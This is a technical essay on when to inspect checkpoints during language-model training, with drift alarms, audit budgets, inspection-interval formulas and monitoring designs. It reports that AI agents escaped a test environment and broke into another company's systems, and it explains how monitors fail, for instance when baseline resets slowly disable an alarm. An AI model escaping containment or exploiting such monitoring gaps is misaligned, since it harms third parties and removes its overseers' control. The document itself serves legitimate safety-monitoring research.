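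The healthy average also changes during a run. In the earlier example, it was 2 and the allowance was 2.5. If a falling learning rate lowered the healthy average to 1, a change that raised the average by 1 would bring it only to 2, and the sum would still tend to fall back to zero. During warmup, when the learning rate is rising, a healthy model might start to produce readings around 3 and set off the alarm repeatedly.

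The form of the change is usually unknown too. Nobody can calculate *L* for a capability that no model has yet acquired. An allowance halfway between the healthy average and the expected new one works only if the real change is at least half as large as expected. With an allowance of 2.5, an average that rises from 2 to 2.4 might not set off the alarm for a very long time. A smaller allowance would catch it, but *H* would have to be higher to prevent false alarms.

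An examiner could run several sums with different allowances, plus a second set for signals that might fall instead of rise. This takes almost no compute, but each sum adds its own false alarms. An examiner who monitors seven independent traits, each with a false alarm every 940 readings on average, will get a false alarm about every 134 readings.

Because of these problems, it is better to choose the threshold from recorded healthy runs than from a formula. The examiner can apply the rule to those recordings and pick the lowest threshold that would have caused an acceptable number of alarms. This method accounts for the correlation between readings without modeling it.

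### Baselines and resets

Recordings from earlier runs can also correct for a changing average. If *b*(*t*) is the average reading at step *t* in those runs and *s*(*t*) is the standard deviation, the examiner replaces each new reading *x* with

*z* = (*x* − *b*(*t*))/*s*(*t*).

For example, if earlier runs averaged 2.0 at step 50,000 with a standard deviation of 0.4, a reading of 3.0 is 2.5 standard deviations above average. This comparison works best when the runs use the same model design, data and learning-rate schedule. Large runs rarely match an earlier one so closely, and a few small runs aren't enough to estimate reliably how often rare false alarms will occur.

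A baseline also includes any transitions that happened in the earlier runs, so the alarm detects departures from the usual course of training. If induction heads always formed around step 5,000, high readings at that point would look normal and might not set off the alarm. Anyone who wants to study induction would have to schedule checks around that step in advance.

When there are no comparable runs, the examiner can use recent readings from the same run as the baseline. But a gradual change may raise the baseline along with the readings, so that the difference never becomes large enough to notice. It helps to leave the latest readings out of the baseline. For instance, a baseline that skips the latest 50 readings and uses the 450 before them wouldn't yet include a change that began 30 readings ago.

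A planned change to training, such as a new data mixture or batch size, calls for a reset because it can move the activations, and the old baseline may no longer apply. The examiner can set the sum to zero and collect a new baseline. Until that baseline is ready, the examiner relies on the restarted schedule of closely spaced checks.

Resetting the alarm's baseline after a planned change can hide the effects of that change. Suppose a new data mixture makes a model less honest within 20 steps and the new baseline begins at step 50. The alarm will compare later readings with those of the less honest model. Comparing the model with a checkpoint saved just before the change avoids this.

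### Starting with a small audit

An alarm can trigger a smaller check before the most expensive one is considered. In *Regime-Conditional Verification*, Sandoval and Topcu (2026) tested a system that starts with a small audit and takes stronger action only if the audit is inconclusive. The system monitors Llama-Guard-3, a language model that classifies conversations as safe or unsafe. Linear probes on the classifier's activations estimate how likely each verdict is to be wrong, and the alarm goes off when probable errors remain more common than before.

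Each of the 100 simulated episodes gradually mixed a new category of harmful content into ordinary conversations. There were ten categories, with ten random seeds for each. After an alarm, the system obtained labels for 300 examples, refitted the probes and tested them on another 300. It passed if the share of harmful content it caught fell by no more than five percentage points and the share of harmless content it wrongly blocked rose by no more than five. If it failed, it could run up to three more audits of 300 labels each.

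The system passed in 79 of the 100 episodes, 64 of them after the first audit. The median episode used 600 labels, including the 300 for testing. For the 21 episodes that failed, the next step would have been to retrain the classifier itself, which the researchers tried in only one case. Allowing much larger audits raised the number of successes to 87.

Many of the systems that Sandoval and Topcu describe as repaired may not have needed much repair. Refitting the probes improved the detection of harmful content in only 44 of the 79 cases, and the median change was 1.4 percentage points. In the other cases, the audit mostly confirmed that the system still met its standard, which is also useful because it prevents unnecessary retraining.

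In a separate test, the alarm went off in all 100 runs with new harmful content and in 14 of 90 runs without any. A simpler monitor, which compared the distribution of the classifier's scores with that of earlier scores, also detected all 100 and gave no false alarms, though it was slightly slower. The researchers note that any alarm could start the same audit.

The study also supports caution about resetting the baseline. In five longer tests, the researchers introduced one harmful category after another, adding each to the baseline after a successful repair. Two of these tests ended when a new category failed to set off the alarm, because the baseline already contained so much harmful material. An examiner who resets the baseline after every drift could gradually disable an alarm in the same way.

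These results concern a finished classifier given new inputs, so the 79 per cent success rate doesn't carry over to a model whose weights are changing. A training run can still use a small audit to decide whether to do a large one. After a drift alarm, an examiner might run a linear probe or a short behavioural test, and train a sparse autoencoder only if the result is unusual.

### OpenAI's staged monitoring

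OpenAI already uses a similar arrangement during reinforcement learning. It expanded its monitoring after an incident in July 2026, when its agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published in August, describes a system with several stages.

In the August design, small classifiers check the model's activations at every token it generates. When they detect possible trouble, automated investigators that use more compute examine the model's actions, its available reasoning and the full sequence of events. They look for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity. When the activity likely violates a critical security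 boundary, the system alerts the responsible teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alert was false.

OpenAI requires this monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which models at least as capable as its Sol model use tools. It estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the inference compute being monitored, meaning the compute used to generate the model's answers. This overhead varies considerably between workloads. It would be a smaller share of the compute for a whole reinforcement learning run, which also includes updating the weights.

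OpenAI's system monitors what a model does during a run, not how the model changes between checkpoints. This monitoring has to be continuous because a harmful action may be over within minutes, whereas checks for persistent changes in the weights can be much less frequent because those changes will still be there at the next checkpoint. The two methods also detect different problems. A model that has been dangerous since the start of a run could set off OpenAI's system without drifting, while a model that acquires a bad disposition but doesn't act on it might drift without setting it off.

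An examiner could use continuous monitoring to decide when to inspect checkpoints. For example, the examiner could count the flagged actions in every 100 training steps and apply a cumulative sum to the counts. A lasting increase would trigger an internal check. The examiner would need to adjust the counts for the tasks in each batch, because some tasks give a model more opportunities to misbehave.

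OpenAI described the system in more detail on 29 October. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning runs now skip the activation classifiers, for reasons to do with the classifiers' sensitivity, and go directly to the next stage, where another AI model reviews the agent's recent reasoning and tool use. It does this at the end of each turn and whenever the agent summarises its earlier work. OpenAI is moving towards intervals of no more than 30 minutes between reviews.

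The activation classifiers still screen other activity, and NDTV Profit reports that a random 5 per cent of what they don't flag also goes to review. If reviewers found two real problems in that sample, they could estimate that the classifiers had missed about 40 in total. An examiner who runs only triggered checks can't make this estimate, because the absence of a signal could mean either that nothing happened or that the signal failed.

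Evidence on how fast the system works is limited. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that OpenAI replayed the recorded activity from the July incident. In the replay, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face's systems. During a training run in September, it flagged a model within 15 minutes of the model reaching the internet, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. The replay tested the system on an incident OpenAI already knew about, and these reports give no false-alarm rate.

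### What an alarm should start

An alarm can start a save, a series of checks or a pause. These use very different amounts of resources, so it makes sense to require more evidence for the ones that use more. An examiner could keep three cumulative sums of the same signal, each with its own threshold and reset to zero after its own alarm. The figures below use the earlier assumptions, with a reading every 10 steps in a run of 143,000 steps.

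| Response | Threshold *H* | False alarms per run | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Save the weights | 3 | 120 | 60 steps |
| Run an expensive check | 5 | 15 | 100 steps |
| Ask someone to consider a pause | 8 | Fewer than 1 | 160 steps |

For a 12-billion-parameter model, the 120 unnecessary saves would take up about 2.9 TB. If each unnecessary check involved training a sparse autoencoder for 20 A100-hours, 15 such checks would take 300 A100-hours, or 0.4 per cent of the compute for training Pythia 12B. Correlated readings would raise these numbers, but the saves would still be manageable.

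When an alarm fires, the training program should first save a checkpoint, because engineers could otherwise recover that state only by replaying training. If the program keeps only recent checkpoints, the alarm should also stop it from overwriting them.

A dense series of checks is the right response when the examiner needs to know what changed and when. The program could save the weights every 10 steps for the next 1,000 steps, and the examiner could start with the first and last checkpoints, as after a planned change. The examiner can use the signal to help decide which check to run. For example, they should test for misaligned behaviour if the model drifts towards power-seeking, and measure induction scores if previous-token scores rise.

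Pausing training is harder to justify for most internal changes. Suppose a researcher needs eight hours to interpret a check on Pythia 12B. Pausing for that long would idle 256 GPUs and waste about 2,050 A100-hours, whether or not the alarm was real. If training continued, that compute would be wasted only if the alarm proved real and the engineers returned to an earlier checkpoint. Continuing therefore usually wastes less compute, provided a suitable checkpoint has been saved.

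This reasoning fails when the model can cause harm during training. Restoring an earlier checkpoint doesn't undo an attack on another company's computers. For reinforcement learning with tools, an automatic pause may therefore be justified despite false alarms. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes guidelines that OpenAI published in September for this kind of training. OpenAI recommends continuous monitoring that misses as little as possible, and alerts that notify a person and can pause the run automatically. Its long-term aim is a safety case for training, meaning a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a run is safe enough to proceed.

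Stopping a run quickly also requires preparation. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese press report, describes a control system at OpenAI that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. It works at the infrastructure level, so research projects don't have to build their own shutdown mechanisms. The report says that after the September incident, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days.

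A developer must also decide what evidence would justify resuming. While its largest planned reinforcement learning run was on hold in August, OpenAI used smaller training runs and evaluations to study the model's behaviour and test its safeguards. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) adds that a model must pass a safety review before moving from research to internal use, and another before release. If an interpretability alarm pauses training, that would be a good time to run the most expensive checks on the saved checkpoints, since the results would arrive before the model changed further.

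## Dividing a budget between scheduled and triggered checks

An examiner with a limited budget has to decide how many checks to schedule in advance and how many to reserve for when an alarm goes off. The best split depends on how much of the budget each check uses, how often transitions happen, and how much harm results from discovering one late. The simplest starting point is evenly spaced checks with no alarm.

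### The best even interval

Suppose each check costs *c*, persistent transitions happen at an average rate of λ per step, and each step of delay in finding one does harm *L*. The unit for all costs is the compute of one training step. With *D* steps between checks, the examiner pays *c*/*D* per step for checking. The average delay is *D*/2, so late discoveries cost another λ*LD*/2 per step, and the total is

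*c*/*D* + λ*LD*/2.

A longer interval lowers the first term and raises the second. The total is lowest where its derivative, −*c*/*D*² + λ*L*/2, equals zero, which gives

*D* = √(2*c*/(λ*L*)).

At this interval the two terms are equal, and the total is √(2*c*λ*L*) per step.

The following example uses invented numbers. A run has 100,000 steps and five expected transitions, so λ is 0.00005. A check uses as much compute as 20 training steps. For Pythia 12B that is about 10 A100-hours, half the earlier estimate for a sparse autoencoder on one layer of a smaller Pythia model. *L* is 1, which would be right if engineers threw away all training since the transition and the delay did no other harm. The best interval is then about 894 steps, which gives 112 checks. Checking and delay each use up the equivalent of about 2,235 steps, for a total of about 4,470, or 4.5 per cent of the run.

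The examiner doesn't need to use exactly this interval. Using *x* times the best interval multiplies the total by (*x* + 1/*x*)/2, so an interval twice or half the best one raises the total by 25 per cent. Checking every 1,000 steps raises it by less than 1 per cent. An estimate of λ or *L* that is wrong by a factor of four changes the interval only by a factor of two, because the formula takes a square root.

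Unreliable checks should be closer together. If each check independently has an 80 per cent chance of finding a transition, the average delay is 0.75*D*, as calculated earlier, so the best interval falls to about 730 steps and the total rises to about 5,480.

### The same rule in crash recovery and maintenance

Engineers use this formula to decide how often to save a program's state, with *c* as the time a save holds up the program and λ as the crash rate. A crash destroys the work done since the last save, which is half an interval on average. The formula is known as the Young/Daly rule, after Young's *A First Order Approximation to the Optimum Checkpoint Interval* (1974) and Daly's *A higher order estimate of the optimum checkpoint interval for restart dumps* (2006). Researchers and practitioners have used Young's formula for fifty years, according to *Optimal Checkpoint Interval with Availability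 as an Objective Function* (2024).

Zhang and colleagues derive the same rule for language model training. If a save stalls training for 15 seconds and the run crashes every three hours, the best interval between saves is about nine and a half minutes. Their formula also includes the time needed to reload the model after a crash, which adds to the total time lost but doesn't affect the best interval. The same would be true of the work needed to repair a model after an internal check finds a problem.

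Zhang and colleagues conclude that the overhead of each save matters more than fine-tuning the interval. The same reasoning applies to internal checks, because the total overhead grows with √*c*. In the example, an equally reliable check with a quarter of the overhead would halve the total.

A crash is obvious as soon as it happens, but a transition has to be discovered. Reliability engineers face that problem with equipment such as standby generators, which can fail without anyone noticing. Barlow, Hunter and Proschan worked out the best inspection times in 1963 for a machine that fails once. If *F*(*t*) is the probability of failure by time *t* and *f*(*t*) is its rate of increase, the inspection times *T*ₖ satisfy

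*T*ₖ₊₁ − *T*ₖ = (*F*(*T*ₖ) − *F*(*T*ₖ₋₁))/*f*(*T*ₖ) − *c*/*L*.

For a constant failure rate, the book chapter *Inspection Policies* gives the exact condition e^(λ*D*) − (1 + λ*D*) = λ*c*/*L*. With the numbers in the example, the interval is 888 steps instead of 894, so the simple formula is accurate enough.

Barlow and colleagues' procedure is awkward for training runs. The examiner has to find the first inspection time by trial and error. The procedure also assumes a pattern of failure typical of machines that wear out, so its inspections get closer together over time, whereas transitions in a training run may become rarer.

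Keller's *Optimum Checking Schedules for Systems Subject to Random Failure* offers a simpler method, which treats the number of checks per unit of time as a smooth curve. Kaio and Osaki (1988), in *Inspection policies*, compared a refined version of this method with the exact solution for a machine that wears out, and found that the approximate schedule cost only about 0.5 per cent more. The approximation works for any pattern of failure, including one in which the failure rate falls.

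### When the rate or the harm changes

Keller's method amounts to applying the formula separately at each point in the run. If the rate and the harm at step *t* are λ(*t*) and *L*(*t*), the best gap around that step is

*D*(*t*) = √(2*c*/(λ(*t*)*L*(*t*))).

Each of the usual schedules therefore makes an assumption about how λ and *L* change:

| Rate of transitions | Harm per step of delay | Best gap between checks |
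|---|---|---|
| Constant | Constant | Constant (even spacing) |
| Falls as 1/*t* | Constant | Grows as √*t* |
| Falls as 1/*t* | Falls as 1/*t* | Grows as *t* (logarithmic spacing) |
| Falls as 1/*t* | Grows as *t* | Constant (even spacing) |

If the rate falls as 1/*t*, the examiner expects the same number of transitions each time the step count doubles. Suppose the five transitions in the example follow this pattern between steps 100 and 100,000, while *L* stays at 1. The best gap is then about 74 steps at step 100, 740 at step 10,000 and 2,350 at step 100,000. This schedule uses 82 checks and has a total overhead of about 3,300 steps, over 25% lower than with even spacing. The *k*th check comes at a step roughly proportional to *k*², so the checks are less concentrated at the start than in a logarithmic schedule.

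Logarithmic spacing also requires the harm of a given delay to fall in proportion to 1/*t*. A delay of 100 steps at step 1,000 would then be as bad as a delay of 1,000 steps at step 10,000. If *L* is 1 at step 1,000, the best gap is always about 24 per cent of the current step, and 29 checks cover the run from step 100 onward.

That assumption suits a scientist who wants to know when abilities form and cares about relative precision, but it suits a developer less well. Discarding 1,000 steps of training wastes the same compute at any point in the run, so a developer concerned with wasted training should treat *L* as constant. *L* may even grow if a more capable model can do more damage. If it grew in proportion to *t*, it would cancel the falling rate, and the developer would return to even spacing.

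Pythia's many early changes and few known late ones are consistent with a falling transition rate but don't show how quickly it falls. No one seems to have published a count of transitions per step across a large run.

Under the assumptions described earlier, with α = 0.4, Michaud and colleagues' theory of quanta predicts that the rate of new skills falls only as *t*^−0.29. With constant harm, the best gap between checks grows as *t*^0.14, or about 40 per cent for every tenfold increase in steps, which is close to even spacing. If the harm is instead proportional to how much text each skill affects, the harm per new skill falls as 1/*t* and the best gap grows as *t*^0.64. The theory therefore gives little support for strict logarithmic spacing, although it is unproven for ordinary text.

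### Adding a trigger

Suppose a trigger promptly catches a share *q* of transitions. The scheduled checks then have to find only the rest, so the best interval between them becomes 1/√(1 − *q*) times as long, and they need only √(1 − *q*) times their previous budget.

In the original example, with a constant rate, a trigger that catches 75 per cent of transitions doubles the interval to about 1,790 steps. The schedule then needs 56 checks, and its total overhead falls from 4,470 to 2,235 steps. At 20 steps per check, the trigger gives a net saving if it starts fewer than about 112 extra checks. About four of these would follow real transitions, and the rest could be false alarms. The limit is about 65 extra checks for a trigger that catches half the transitions and about 153 for one that catches 90 per cent.

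The trigger's overhead reduces these limits slightly. By the earlier estimate, measuring drift every 10 steps takes 0.04 per cent of training compute, as much as two checks. If the alarm comes 100 steps after each transition it catches, the delays are equivalent to another 19 checks. That leaves room for about 91 extra checks.

The next table shows the trade-off by dividing the same 112 checks between a schedule and a cumulative-sum alarm. It uses the false-alarm rates and delays from the previous section, with the signal read every 10 steps. It assumes that the alarm catches 75 per cent of transitions at every threshold, and that a triggered check tests only for the kind of change the signal suggests.

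| Alarm threshold | Triggered checks | Scheduled checks | Total delay over five transitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No alarm | 0 | 112 | 2,230 steps |
| 3 | 88 | 24 | 2,810 steps |
| 5 | 14 | 98 | 1,020 steps |
| 8 | 4 | 108 | 1,180 steps |

With a threshold of 5, the alarm uses only one check in eight but cuts the total delay by more than half. With a threshold of 3, false alarms use up so many checks that the examiner would do better without an alarm. Correlated readings would cause more false alarms at every threshold. But if triggered checks were as thorough as scheduled ones, those started by false alarms would sometimes find transitions the trigger had missed, and a noisy alarm would do better than it does in the table.

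Another option is to run a quicker check on its own schedule. *Towards Optimal Multi-Level Checkpointing* (Benoit, Cavelan and colleagues, 2017) analyses systems that save their state in several ways, each suited to a different kind of failure. The lowest total overhead per unit of time is roughly the sum of √(2λ*c*) over the kinds of failure, where λ is the rate of each kind and *c* is the time the corresponding save takes. Suppose a behavioural test that takes one step could find four of the five transitions, while the fifth required the 20-step check. The examiner would run the test every 224 steps and the larger check every 2,000, for a total overhead of about 2,890 steps. This saves less than the 75 per cent trigger does before counting the overhead of its alarms, but nobody has to set an alarm threshold.

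### Why some scheduled checks must remain

The better a trigger seems, the fewer scheduled checks the formula gives. If *q* were 100 per cent, it would give none. But a missed transition looks the same as no transition, so an overestimate of *q* can go unnoticed.

With the 75 per cent trigger and no scheduled checks, an average of 1.25 transitions would go undetected until someone examined the finished model. Each would do harm for about 50,000 steps, for an average total of 62,500. With the 56 scheduled checks, the total was 2,235 steps, plus whatever the alarms added.

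Scheduled checks also limit the damage if the trigger stops working altogether, perhaps because a probe is out of date. With checks every 1,790 steps and no working trigger, a total of about 5,590 steps would be lost, 25 per cent more than under the best schedule for an examiner without a trigger.

Relying on a miss rate measured under favourable conditions can lead to much greater losses. The miss rate of Nghiem and colleagues' monitor rose from 1.8 per cent overall to at least 85 per cent on three of the four models when the calibration data changed. If those figures are treated as shares of transitions, an examiner who expected to miss 1.8 per cent would schedule a check only every 6,670 steps. If the trigger actually missed 85 per cent, the total would be about 14,500 steps, more than three times the total without a trigger. It is safer to choose the interval using a pessimistic estimate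 of *q*.

A single run has too few transitions to measure *q* well, so examiners need to combine results from many runs. They also need scheduled checks in those runs to find what the trigger missed.

*When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026) studies a similar problem in product development at Spotify. A team improving an AI product can test each change on users or rely on a cheaper offline evaluation. Under Schultzberg's rule, the team releases changes that do very well in the evaluation, rejects those that do very badly, and tests the rest on users. Nobody measures how the changes released without a user test affect users. Schultzberg proves that if the evaluation becomes misleading only for those changes, no statistical test of the data the team does collect can detect it.

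The proposed remedy is to test a random sample of the untested releases on users. Schultzberg simulated this in rounds of 150 proposed changes. From the seventh round on, the changes with the largest gains in the evaluation made the product worse, as could happen if developers learned to exploit the evaluation.

Without audits, the rule released about 19 changes per round, and about 31 per cent of them were harmful, against a promised limit of 10 per cent. An alarm that monitored only the ordinary user tests detected the problem in 1.7 per cent of simulations. When the team audited 40 per cent of releases, the same kind of alarm detected the problem in 96 per cent, a median of 3.5 rounds after it began. Audits reduced harmful releases after that point from 59 to 23 per simulation.

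The audit rate of 40 per cent doesn't carry over to training runs. With only 19 releases per round, it meant about eight audits. In the training example, 40 per cent of 10,000 drift readings would mean 4,000 checks, which would use 80,000 steps. Schultzberg leaves the best rate open and notes that any rate above zero works eventually and that higher rates give faster detection. The result still supports keeping some checks that don't depend on the signal.

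Sandoval and Topcu acknowledge a related limit in their monitor for safety classifiers. It can miss a decline in a classifier's performance if the number of probable errors it reports stays the same. A simpler monitor that counted blocked conversations would have a more obvious gap, because it wouldn't count harmful material that the classifier wrongly allows.

### Random or regular timing

Schultzberg's audits cover randomly chosen releases so that the sample represents all of them. But when checks are spread over time, random timing doubles the average delay between a transition and the next check. With an average of *D* steps between checks, the average delay is *D* steps, compared with *D*/2 for even spacing, because a transition is more likely to fall in a long gap than in a short one. In the example, the best random schedule has 158 checks and a total of about 6,320 steps, 41 per cent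 more than the best even schedule.

Viscolani (1992), in *Random inspection schedules with non-decreasing intensity*, explains when random timing is necessary. A tax evader who knows when the inspector is coming can start paying just before the visit. If the inspector can see only what is happening during the visit, regular visits will miss most of the evasion.

Examining a saved copy gives the model in training no information about the schedule, so random timing is less useful there than when an outside assessor inspects a developer's checkpoints. A developer who knew in advance which checkpoints the assessor would request could prepare them, or avoid risky training around those steps.

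A compromise is to divide the run into equal blocks and check at one random point in each. The average delay is then 7/12 of a block instead of half a block, and the total cost is only about 8 per cent higher than with even spacing. The delay is always less than two blocks, whereas with fully random checks it has no fixed limit. If the only concern is that checks might coincide with changes at round-numbered steps, the random starting point described earlier is enough.

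### When the rate and the harm are unknown

A serious objection to all these calculations is that nobody knows λ or *L* for the changes that matter most. For example, we have no record from which to estimate how often scheming emerges. The harm could range from some wasted compute to damage that engineers can't undo.

The formula also treats rare severe changes the same as common mild ones when their average harm is equal. Five expected transitions with a harm of 1 per step lead to the same interval as a 1 per cent chance of one transition with a harm of 500 per step, but a developer may reasonably want more protection against the severe case. Benoit, Perotin and colleagues (2021) make a related point about programs that run many tasks at once in *Checkpointing Workflows à la Young/Daly Is Not Good Enough*. More tasks mean a greater risk that one will be severely delayed, which can justify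 saving more often than the Young/Daly rule recommends. A company with many training runs might check more often for a similar reason.

An examiner who has only a rough range for *L* can calculate the best interval at each end of it. If *L* could be anywhere from 0.1 to 10, the best interval in the example is between 2,830 and 283 steps. With the middle value, 894, the total loss is at most 74 per cent higher than with the best interval, but that excess is about 1,050 steps if *L* turns out to be 0.1 and about 10,450 if it is 10. An examiner worried about severe harm should therefore choose an interval nearer 283 steps. Checking every 283 steps takes 353 checks and about 7 per cent of the run's compute.

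A team can also plan for the worst case without a full set of probabilities. Keller includes such a schedule for an unknown probability of failure. In *Maintenance when Failure Distribution of Equipment is Only Partially Known*, Kander and Raviv (1974) minimise the highest expected cost when the examiner knows only that the failure rate rises and when a given share of machines will have failed. The assumption of a rising rate may not hold in training.

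The simplest way to plan for the worst case is to decide how long a delay is tolerable. If developers must find any persistent transition within 500 steps, they need a check every 500 steps, whatever the values of λ and *L*. In the example, this takes 200 checks and 4 per cent of the run's compute. The guarantee holds only if the checks don't miss the transition and the results arrive promptly. A developer who keeps checkpoints from only the last 1,000 steps can tolerate a delay of at most 1,000 steps, because after that there may be no earlier state to return to. If the harm becomes irreversible after a certain number of steps, the interval between checks must be shorter than that.

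Developers who can estimate the rate but not the harm can instead limit the chance of having an undetected problem at any given moment. *Inspection Policies* describes this method for standby generators, where the aim is to make it unlikely that the generator has already failed when the power goes out. The US Federal Railroad Administration developed a procedure that limits the percentage of failed units among equipment in service. For a training run, the probability of an undetected problem is about λ*D*/2 if engineers fix each problem when they find it. Keeping it below 1 per cent in the example requires a check every 400 steps.

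Setting aside a fixed share of compute for scheduled checks requires no estimates, but it implies a judgement about the risk, because each share is the best choice for only one value of λ*L*. If *s* is the share, that value is 2*s*²/*c*. In the example, a share of 2 per cent allows 100 checks, one every 1,000 steps, and is the best choice when λ*L* is 0.00004. Over 100,000 steps, this corresponds to a 10 per cent chance of one transition that does 40 steps' worth of harm for every step of delay. Developers who think the danger is greater should spend more than 2 per cent, and twice as much if they think it is four times as great.
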